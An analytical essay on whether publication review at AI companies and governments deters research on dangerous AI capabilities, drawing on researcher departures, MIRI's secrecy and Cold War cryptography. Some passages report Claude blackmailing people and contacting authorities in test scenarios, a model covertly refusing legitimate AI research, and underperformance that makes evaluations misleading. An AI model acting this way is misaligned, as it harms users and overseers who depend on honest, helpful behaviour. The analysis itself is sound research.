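An earlier departure from OpenAI is more relevant to safety research. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company and advised it on its readiness for more capable AI, left in October 2024. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the constraints had "become too much" for him. So many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.

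Of the named researchers, Brundage came closest to saying that review had limited his research. He did not say whether OpenAI had blocked papers he had written or whether he had decided not to start some papers at all. He also left OpenAI because he lacked time for some of his topics, wanted to be more independent, and felt he had done much of what he joined to do. He could not say which reason mattered most.

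### Extra review at Meta

In 2025, Meta added another layer of review for papers from Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), its long-standing research laboratory, according to two people familiar with the policy cited by The Information. Six people said that some members of FAIR saw it as a restriction on their earlier freedom to share research. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute more to its products and to spend less time on publications that could help competitors.

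Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, was unhappy enough about the new review to tell colleagues that September that perhaps he should quit as the lab's chief scientist, according to two of the people. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also links his thoughts of stepping down partly to Meta's choice of another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratories.

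FAIR had also been losing researchers before the new review. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the 14 researchers who wrote its paper on Llama, Meta's language model, had left the company within six months of the paper's release in February 2023, and that at least eight leading researchers left in the year before April 2025. Attributing every departure after the policy change to review would therefore exaggerate its effect.

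The same problem affects any attempt to measure changes in topic. Meta and DeepMind tightened review while also moving people towards products. DeepMind had reassigned most of the people who wrote its paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, within about a year, according to a *Financial Times* report from July 2026 that Nolan cites. Some went to Gemini projects and others to fields such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Managers might have made the same decisions under the old publication rules. A fall in open-ended research at either company could come from review, reassignment or both.

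### Who left, and what they did next

The three named researchers who complained about publication at DeepMind and OpenAI all continued research elsewhere or planned to, which is displacement in the sense used earlier. Carlini moved to Anthropic to continue studying how people can attack AI systems. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit and to study subjects such as AI progress and the regulation of advanced AI.

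Researchers who leave AI companies can still lose access and influence. Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. Carlini considered starting a nonprofit or applying for a university post, but he chose another AI company, Anthropic, mainly because he wanted to influence the design of large models before their release. He believed that Anthropic published safety research and kept product development private. He also admitted that he had received "special treatment" and did not know whether other researchers could get the same assurances.

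These researchers were unusually well placed to leave. Carlini called it a huge privilege to be able to leave a good job because its rules annoyed him. A junior researcher with a mortgage or a work visa might stay and choose a topic that reviewers will approve, with no reason to write about it publicly. Accounts by people who left will therefore tend to show displacement even if quiet changes of topic are more common.

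Hiring data are broader, but they do not isolate the effect of publication rules. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive.

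Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the departures, including aggressive offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Where people went also suggests that limits on publishing were not the main reason many of them left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the report, 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, where staff had also complained about such limits. A quarter went to Anthropic. Some of them may have shared Carlini's view of its attitude to safety research, but the shares were also an incentive.

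Scientists appear to value the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists. He compared offers made to the same person, because firms that encourage publication may also hire better scientists, who can command higher pay, and this would distort a simple comparison of salaries between firms. The offers that allowed more scientific freedom, including the freedom to publish, tended to come with lower salaries.

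If AI researchers are similar, a company that tightens review takes away some of the freedom to publish for which its staff had accepted lower pay. It can raise their pay or lose some of those who care most about publishing. AI companies have recently offered salaries that Nolan compares with those of professional athletes, and such pay could keep researchers in jobs where they publish less than they would like. Low turnover would then be poor evidence that review had no effect. But Stern studied the choice between jobs, so his result doesn't show how much a 5% risk to one paper affects the choice between two projects at the same company.

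### Agreements that continue after the job

Researchers who leave a company may still not be free to discuss everything they learned there. In autumn 2026 some of Google DeepMind's British staff protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. On 21 October Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit over Google's military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, described a similar restriction to the BBC that day. *The Washington Post* later reviewed a contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

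Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It has since removed the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts, but not from existing ones. Employees asked for changes to those too, because a promise not to enforce a clause gives them less certainty than removing it. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and concern certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

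A non-disparagement clause does not involve reviewing a finished paper, but it could still affect whether research blocked at one company is done elsewhere. For example, a researcher might resign because DeepMind will not let her publish a study of faults in Gemini. She might be able to repeat the study elsewhere using only public information, but worry that her conclusions would count as criticism of her former employer. Studying another company's model would look safer. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause, but thought that in that case its purpose would be to "intimidate people".

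Kirsch and Liguori, who had both resigned over military work, spoke publicly despite the clause. One of the employees who protested explained in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* that they wanted to be able to warn the public about the risks of AI. None of these accounts describes anyone dropping a research project because of the clause.

### Questions that Meta staff could not ask

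The most direct allegation that a technology company's controls left subjects unstudied concerns Meta's virtual reality products. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta had suppressed research on risks to children. They alleged that its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety studies, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

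One whistleblower wrote of a "variety of topics going un-researched", including bullying, grooming and body image among young users. Senator Blackburn's office quoted the remark in a letter, along with the claim that internal experts could support only "non-sensitive" topics. Researchers also reported explicit guidance not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or concerns about their bodies.

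This evidence is stronger than an anonymous remark to a journalist. Sattizahn (2025), one of the whistleblowers, told the Senate that the group had provided six sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta disputes their account, and its spokesperson said the disclosure had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative".

If the allegations are true, Meta's controls prevented some research from being done at all. The researchers studied Meta's products for the company, so losing academic credit for a barred paper was probably not their main concern. The alleged pressure came instead from lawyers and managers who did not want certain findings to exist. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm may avoid investigating harm if regulators could use what it finds, which is one possible reason for that pressure. An AI company could likewise tell its staff not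 to test whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice. Such an instruction would leave no barred paper as evidence, so an outside auditor would have to look for it in research plans and correspondence with lawyers.

### When OpenAI withheld GPT-2

Withholding research can also attract people to a subject. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and published a paper describing it. The company feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

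In August, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to develop defences against machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also tried to reproduce GPT-2 that summer and planned to release the result, but changed his mind after discussing it with people including OpenAI staff.

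OpenAI's decision made reproducing GPT-2 more rewarding. Copying a model that anyone could download would have attracted little attention, but the press had covered this one as too dangerous to release. The outsiders could also follow a published paper, and they didn't need approval from an employer's review committee to release their work. People still disagree about how to interpret the episode. In 2025, Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its approach to the launch (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

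The GPT-2 case is weak evidence of what happens when a company blocks a paper. OpenAI withheld a model but announced what it was withholding, and its researchers still got credit for the paper. When DeepMind holds back a study, outsiders may not know it exists, so they cannot set out to reproduce it, though they may still reach the same result independently. Gokaslan and Cohen released their model about six months after OpenAI's announcement, which is also the length of DeepMind's reported embargo. An author who waits that long could find that someone else has already published her result.

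## Do safety researchers avoid studying dangerous capabilities?

Some AI safety researchers say they have held back from ideas that might be dangerous, mostly because they feared their own work would speed up AI development, not because they feared a reviewer would block a paper. These researchers were working on theory rather than testing what AI models can do. Several people who have worked at AI companies describe how freely they could publish about safety, and some complain about it, but none reports dropping a dangerous-capability project because of review.

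Accounts like these cannot show how common such decisions are, because researchers have little reason to write about projects they never began. A researcher who dropped a project because its results would have been too dangerous to publish also can't easily describe it in public, since the description might itself be an information hazard. Silence from people who study biological weapons or hacking is therefore weak evidence that review has deterred nobody.

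### Why safety researchers might react differently

People who test for dangerous capabilities have the most trouble publishing when they find something important. A reviewer who blocks mainly alarming results can deter more research than we would expect from the overall refusal rate, as shown in the earlier model of selective review.

Alarming results can also bring a company bad press. Anthropic reported that its Claude model, in test scenarios, had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. In the comments on *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post about safety work that AI companies keep to themselves, one reader wrote that news articles had vilified Claude and that Anthropic was "being punished" for its openness. Another thought some of the criticism was fair, because Anthropic seemed to present contacting the authorities as a feature. A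 third pointed out that Anthropic's own document had called such behaviour concerning. Whether or not the coverage was fair, a company that expects more of it has a reason to scrutinise similar papers before publishing them.

When researchers outside the companies don't publish a result, few people can act on it. A university researcher can write to the developer but cannot make it respond, and she may have no way to reach other developers whose models share the fault.

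The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI companies have agreed to share safety information, could pass warnings between its members. The forum post urged readers to support the body. When a reader asked how independent and effective it was, the post's author conceded having relied mostly on the body's own account and noted that the full text of the companies' agreement was not public.

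Safety researchers are also harder to deter because many already accept some secrecy. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review before publication. One reason for caution, according to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, is that an organisation can release a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. They also cite a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

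Researchers who join such a company know that some of their work will stay private. If they care mainly about how the company uses their findings, having a paper refused gives them no reason to change topic. Government evaluators may be in a similar position, since officials expected CAISI to keep testing models while it paused its public reports.

Review is probably a much stronger deterrent for an outside researcher who wants to warn the public than for an employee whose managers act on private reports. A survey that combined the two groups could find a small average effect and miss a large effect among outsiders.

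### Ideas that MIRI's researchers avoided

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about open publishing.

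Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He thought it was very hard to predict whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make the computer any faster, so an alignment insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two a new alignment insight would resemble, and that it might take years to find out.

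Soares also thought this uncertainty was already holding back MIRI's research. Checking an idea for dangerous implications takes a lot of effort, so researchers usually had not done it, and many would "flinch away" from having the idea at all. MIRI then tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would leave the room only after a slow approval process, if at all, and only with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. He believed the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

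This is direct testimony that safety researchers avoided certain ideas, but they did so because they expected their work to become public, not because of publication review. A rule that kept the work secret encouraged them to pursue such ideas.

The earlier model of a choice between two projects can show how that might happen. In the starting case, publishing project A is worth 10 to the researcher, a barred paper is worth 2, the work costs 4 and her alternative is worth 5. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the result will help someone build dangerous AI, and that she would count the harm from publishing it as 20. If she has to publish whatever she finds, A is worth

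10 − 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 4,

so she chooses the alternative. If she can keep a harmful result private, A is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 4 = 5.2,

and she chooses A.

The benefit disappears if she cannot trust the reviewer to clear harmless results. If a committee stops every harmful paper but also mistakenly bars 5% of harmless ones, A's value falls to 4.84 and she goes back to the alternative. In this example, any error rate above about 2.8% would have the same effect.

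Researchers can withhold dangerous results without any rule, but Soares argued that in an open organisation they have to judge whether an idea is safe to share before discussing it even with colleagues. MIRI's policy let them discuss the idea first and postponed that judgement until someone wanted to release it more widely. Soares said this delay helped researchers even when they later concluded that their fears had been "paranoid or silly".

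His evidence is limited because he was defending a policy he had helped to choose, gave no figures, and had no comparison group. Retreats may also help people think for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so an open retreat might have had a similar effect. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and that much of the retreats' energy presumably came from their novelty and limited length.

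MIRI's staff also had less to lose from secrecy than most scientists. Soares admitted that he was uncomfortable writing for academic venues, because none wanted papers whose main result was that the researchers were less confused than before. The institute also kept receiving money despite its secrecy. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million in donations and grants that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. A doctoral student who needs three papers to get a job could not count on the same support.

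### What secrecy did to MIRI's own projects

Whether or not secrecy freed MIRI's researchers to think, Soares wrote in the 2020 update that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The research aimed to find new foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. He did not assess the effect of secrecy.

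A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", even though it had produced essentially nothing. An ambitious project can fail under any publication policy, so this outcome is weak evidence about whether the policy helped.

Thomas Kwa, who worked with Soares from September 2022 to September 2023, gave a more critical account in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue with two forum users. His team wanted to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa described an "info bubble" around the project, in which members could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his outside the team.

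The purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea a member had might owe something to him. Before sharing an idea, the team would have had to discuss at length which earlier ideas it came from. Kwa thought this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything".

The rule therefore discouraged the team from sharing its research but not from doing it. Secrecy may even have prolonged a weak project by delaying outside criticism, although the usual worry about publication review is that it might stop good projects. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

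Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas about how minds work from the team, because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable. Kwa thought full access to these ideas would have made the project more likely to succeed, though he was not sure it would have been enough. He blamed the project's failure mostly on the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

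When Kwa left the secret programme, he looked for work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and on control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are not aligned. He wanted projects where he could find out sooner whether he was making progress. He did not give secrecy as his reason for leaving, but someone counting topics might infer it because he moved to a more open field.

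MIRI's experience has only limited relevance to dangerous-capability research. Its staff were developing theory under a rule their own organisation had chosen. Researchers who test whether a model can help with a cyberattack usually have a clearer idea of what the harmful result would be, and they can find out within weeks whether the test works. They have more reason to expect a reviewer to object to specific details in their paper than to fear that an ordinary idea will turn out to be dangerous years later.

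### Secrecy from the start

Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted an *Information Hazard Policy* that applies while research is still under way. Employees share secret work only with people who need to know. Someone on a secret project may tell other colleagues that she is working on one, but nothing more. Ideally, people who do not need to know should not learn how many such projects exist. If asked directly, staff should explain that they are following a policy that hides some information, and why. In the version Conjecture posted for other researchers to use, its example of hazardous information is anything that brings forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

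An employee who joins a secret project under these rules knows at the start that she will probably get no public credit. Unlike the invented team, she does not risk eight months of work on a committee's later decision. In the model, she chooses between 2 and 10 before she spends any effort, so only people who need publications will avoid secret projects. The rules may still deter research, but nobody loses finished work without warning.

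The same rules would make it almost impossible for a colleague to notice deterrence, because someone who was never meant to know about a secret project could not learn that it had stopped. An outside auditor would need the company's permission to count its secret projects, let alone ask why some had ended. Rules like Conjecture's also make it hard for staff to learn from precedent, because they cannot see what kinds of work the company has kept private.

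Some people in the field think this kind of caution has spread too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a forum post from October 2023, complained that slowing AI down had become an end in itself for people who were supposed to be making it safe. Almost any research can seem to speed up AI, directly or indirectly, and the post described the alignment community as "becoming paralyzed" by this worry.

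If that is right, safety researchers may be deterring one another even without a reviewer. A researcher may decide not to look for a result she would not publish. Penney's theory that chilling effects are mainly a form of conformity fits this situation better than the idea that researchers calculate the risk of refusal, because no committee has set a rule and nobody knows what the penalty would be. But the complaint is one person's impression of a community, and the word "paralyzed" does not show how many people changed their work.

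How to encourage this research depends on what deters researchers. Telling a researcher that reviewers bar only 1% of papers would not help if she fears that her paper will be published and do harm. She might be more willing to start if someone she trusted could check the result privately before anyone else saw it.

### What people at AI companies have said

The 2025 post on closed-door research comes closer to addressing publication review, because its author asked current and former employees of AI companies what they could publish. The author, then a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, concluded with confidence that leading companies were keeping at least some safety research internal, but was much less sure why.

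One person who had done policy research at OpenAI said that publishing there had become harder over the past few years because authors needed more approvals. This person said it was "much harder" to publish a policy paper that described a problem but offered no solution. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI had disbanded that team by the time the post appeared, so its experience may no longer be typical.

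A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A lead researcher there gave a similar answer for the later post, saying people were "generally very free to publish things". Teams still weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

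The policy researcher's remark about solutions matters most for research on dangerous capabilities, which largely consists of finding problems. A team that shows a model can help with an attack may not know how to prevent it, and may not find a way if Shevlane and Dafoe are right that many weaknesses in AI have no easy fix. Researchers who expect reviewers to ask for a solution could respond by choosing problems they already know how to fix. They would still publish on dangerous capabilities, so the number of papers might not fall, but problems without a fix would get less attention. However, the researcher was talking about policy papers and did not say that anyone had made this choice.

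The post relies on four unnamed people whom the author happened to be able to reach, and they cannot represent the staff of two companies. The author acknowledged that the information was neither thorough nor balanced. The author also left out obvious dual-use work, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards, reasoning that companies may have good reasons to keep it private. The post therefore provides little evidence about the research that publication review is most likely to affect.

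The author suspected that most unpublished work stays unpublished for mundane reasons, because writing a paper takes time and many results are small improvements that few outsiders would read. Suppose a company has 50 unpublished safety projects. Staff never wrote up 40, reviewers blocked four, and researchers withheld six because they expected a refusal. Only those last six would be evidence that the prospect of review changed what researchers did, and because those projects were finished, they wouldn't show that it deterred anyone from starting one.

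Information can also spread without a paper. One of the former OpenAI employees said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which the author thought might help companies based near each other. A result barred from publication may therefore still do some good. The author doubted that informal sharing would reach laboratories in China, and it would probably not reach a university researcher who knows no one at the company either.

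### Other reasons a project might not start

A researcher may abandon a dangerous-capability project because of trouble with the experiment, long before she thinks about the paper. Asking whether she would have continued if she were guaranteed publication can help determine whether publication review deterred her.

| Obstacle | What it prevents | Would a guarantee of publication remove it? |
|---|---|---|
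| Publication review | Release of a finished result | Yes |
| Account bans and lawsuits | Testing the model, and sometimes releasing the result | Only the part that concerns release |
| Refusals and hidden limits in the model | Running the experiment properly | No |
| Cost and closed models | Starting the work at a university | No |
| Loss of funding | Paying for the work | No |
| A criminal law against the research | The research itself | No |

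The threat of account bans and lawsuits can deter researchers from studying AI models as well as from releasing their findings. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of service discouraged outsiders from testing models in good faith. Some researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they did such research or released what they found. The paper proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish public-interest safety research in either way. A researcher who fears a ban for running the tests would still fear it if her paper were guaranteed publication.

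In June 2026, researchers accused Anthropic of restricting, without telling them, how far its new model Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the policy as "secret sabotage".

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert writes that Anthropic backed down, and argues that it should have set up a programme from the beginning to give academics and nonprofit workers access without the safeguards. His article also includes a comment from a researcher who builds language models of genomes. This researcher "won't even try" to talk to Fable, expecting its filters to block legitimate work, which is how a chilling effect operates. But the obstacle was a tool that might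 refuse to help, and the researcher could use a different one.

Unlike an open refusal, a hidden limit on a model can lead a researcher to drop a project without learning that any rule was involved. If the model performs worse on certain tasks, she may conclude that her method has failed. Kempner's survey could not have detected such a case, because the scientist would not know there was anything to report. Hidden limits could also make capability tests misleading, since a model that underperforms during an evaluation will look less dangerous than it is.

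A decision by the US Commerce Department then led Anthropic to shut off the affected models for all users while it tried to persuade the White House to change course, CyberScoop reported. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government might weaken the country's defences against hacking. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

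Stamos and the others feared that companies would stop building tools to find and repair software faults. They made this prediction within days of the event and did not report any projects that had ended. The government had restricted a model rather than a paper, so a drop in published cyber research after June 2026 could come from lost access to a model. A researcher who compared the months before and after without allowing for this might wrongly blame publication review for the decline.

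Training costs and limited access to models have a slower effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most universities cannot afford that, and companies do not give outsiders access to the internals of their best models. Many researchers therefore feel that they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems, which pushes them towards the employers with the most control over publication. A researcher may accept that control in exchange for access, and would then face publication review because of a decision made for other reasons.

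Some obstacles to research are hard to classify. A secrecy law of the kind that Mark and Scher discuss would punish people for publishing, so a guarantee of publication would remove the threat, but the law might also deter them from research they could legally do in private. Lost funding can be equally ambiguous. Review has deterred a researcher who turns down a grant because the funder insists on reviewing her papers, but not one whose funder has lost interest in dangerous capabilities, though both projects end for lack of money.

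### Why growth in published evaluations would not settle the question

Organisations continued to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities in 2026, including DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI. These publications show that review has not stopped the whole field. They do not prove that review deters no one, because the number of published evaluations can grow quickly even while researchers abandon more and more projects.

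The earlier formula for barred papers can be adapted to show this. With *N* intended projects, a share *d* deterred and a share *r* of submissions barred, the number of published papers is

*P* = *N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose that in one year researchers would do *N* = 100 projects if there were no review. Review deters none of them and reviewers bar 10% of submissions, so 90 papers appear. Two years later, models are more capable, so there is much more to test and *N* has risen to 300. Review now deters a third of the projects and reviewers still bar 10% of submissions, so 300 × ⅔ × 0.9 = 180 papers appear. Publications have doubled even though review has deterred 100 projects.

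There are good reasons to expect *N* to rise. Each new model needs testing, and the list of dangerous abilities to test for grows as models become more capable. Governments and companies may also require evaluations before a release, which creates work regardless of how researchers feel about publishing it. These changes alone could produce all of the growth in the number of papers.

Another measure is the share of safety papers that deal with dangerous capabilities. Using the share would remove some of the effect of the field's general growth, but not the effect of a sudden rise in demand for capability tests. Even if the share rose from 10% to 15%, it might have risen to 20% without review.

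A count of evaluations would also not show whether researchers had moved from open-ended searches to safer benchmarks. The count might even rise, because a team can run a finished benchmark on 30 models with little extra effort.

A comparison between researchers who are more and less exposed to publication review would be better evidence against deterrence. Suppose open-ended evaluations grew just as fast at companies that tightened their publication rules as at similar companies that did not, and few researchers moved between them. Strong deterrence would then seem unlikely, especially if private evaluations at the stricter companies had grown at the same rate. If growth slowed only in published evaluations, the stricter companies might be rejecting more papers while their researchers carried on as before.

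## What happened when governments could keep cryptography and inventions secret?

Governments have suppressed finished work more forcefully than an AI company's review committee can, and the effects of government suppression are better documented. American cryptographers kept publishing during a dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the late 1970s. Universities usually negotiated publication restrictions out of their research contracts but turned some contracts down. The clearest change of direction came after the Second World War, when firms that had received many secrecy orders became less likely to patent in the same fields.

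### Secrecy orders on cryptographers

The NSA decodes foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. When academics began to publish powerful encryption methods in the 1970s, the agency feared that other countries would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, planned a symposium that included several important papers on cryptography. One of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that presenting them might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director later denied trying to suppress scholarly work, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium and the government took no action.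 But faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers, to make sure of legal backing from their universities.

That October the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he described it to anyone except federal agents, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and no end date, and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler received a similar order. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the order on the scrambler in October.

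The NSA also commented on research before it began. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government funder, sent it cryptography proposals for review but kept the right to decide for itself. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, because it thought publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security. It suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. The NSF funded both. It required Adleman to hold back, for up to 60 days, any results that might need classifying while officials checked them. Rivest's employer, MIT, objected to that wording, and he got his grant in September 1981 after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

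In Wallerstein's account, none of these disputes ended a research project. They took up people's time and made them worry about legal trouble, and the graduate students at the symposium gave up presenting their own work.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA tried and failed to get Congress to limit the publication of cryptography research, so it turned to voluntary review. A nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, worked out the details. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

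The group recommended a review process that would be voluntary for both authors and journals. An author could send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

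By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial number. But authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers.

The scheme is also weak evidence about binding review, such as an AI company's review of its employees' papers, because cryptographers could publish even if the NSA objected. In the earlier model of a choice between two projects, deterrence depends on how much a researcher loses if the reviewer objects. The cryptographers had little to lose, so they had little reason to change topic.

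Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the plan. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get through while the journal and the agency were both reviewing it.

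Open research on cryptography continued, and the NSA itself began to fund it, making its first grant for unclassified work in the 1982 fiscal year. The agency expected more researchers to enter the field, partly because private companies were taking an interest. Banks, for example, needed encryption for wire transfers, and a federal standard adopted in 1977 had made encryption easier for companies to use. This demand would have drawn people into cryptography with or without review, so the field's growth doesn't show that review deterred nobody.

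Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Most cryptographers worked with one another, few of their papers caused problems, and the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself. Research on dangerous AI capabilities involves many more people and organisations. A large AI company may understand its own models as well as the NSA understood cryptography, but it also has commercial reasons to object to a paper.

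### Bernstein and the export rules

American export law treated encryption software as a weapon until the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer before publishing the code for his encryption program, Snuffle, abroad. He sued over the licensing requirement. He had already written the program, so the rule affected who could read it but didn't deter him from writing it.

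In 1996, a district court sided with Daniel Bernstein in his challenge to the export rules on encryption. That same year, the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department. In 2000, it dropped most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software. An appeals court also held that year that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching foreign students about encryption software.

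We cannot tell how much of the later freedom to publish came from Bernstein's case, because the lawsuits were only one source of pressure. American companies had to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home and complained that this put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Phil Zimmermann had put a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet, and activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

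The export rules clearly changed what companies sold, but there is much less evidence that they changed what cryptographers studied. One reason may be that anyone with an ordinary computer could turn a published algorithm into a working program, which made the rules hard to enforce and publishing worth fighting for. A way around an AI model's safeguards is just as easy to copy. But if a company kept secret the results of an experiment that required training a leading model, only a few others could repeat it.

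### Secret patents in the Second World War

The power behind Davida's order dates from the First World War, and the government used it most heavily in the Second. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The process had four steps:

1. A patent examiner read the application and, if it seemed relevant to national defence, passed it to a special office.
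2. Technical staff from four government agencies assessed it. A recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order.
3. The Patent Office stopped examining the application and sent the applicant a standard letter, which offered no way to appeal.
4. The applicant could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment if the patent was eventually granted.

This control usually applied after the research was done, because a firm had finished its invention by the time it applied for a patent. A refusal was a serious commercial loss, since the firm could still use the invention internally but could not sell a product that would reveal it.

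By mid-June 1945 the US Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. In the peak year, it ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in radar and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

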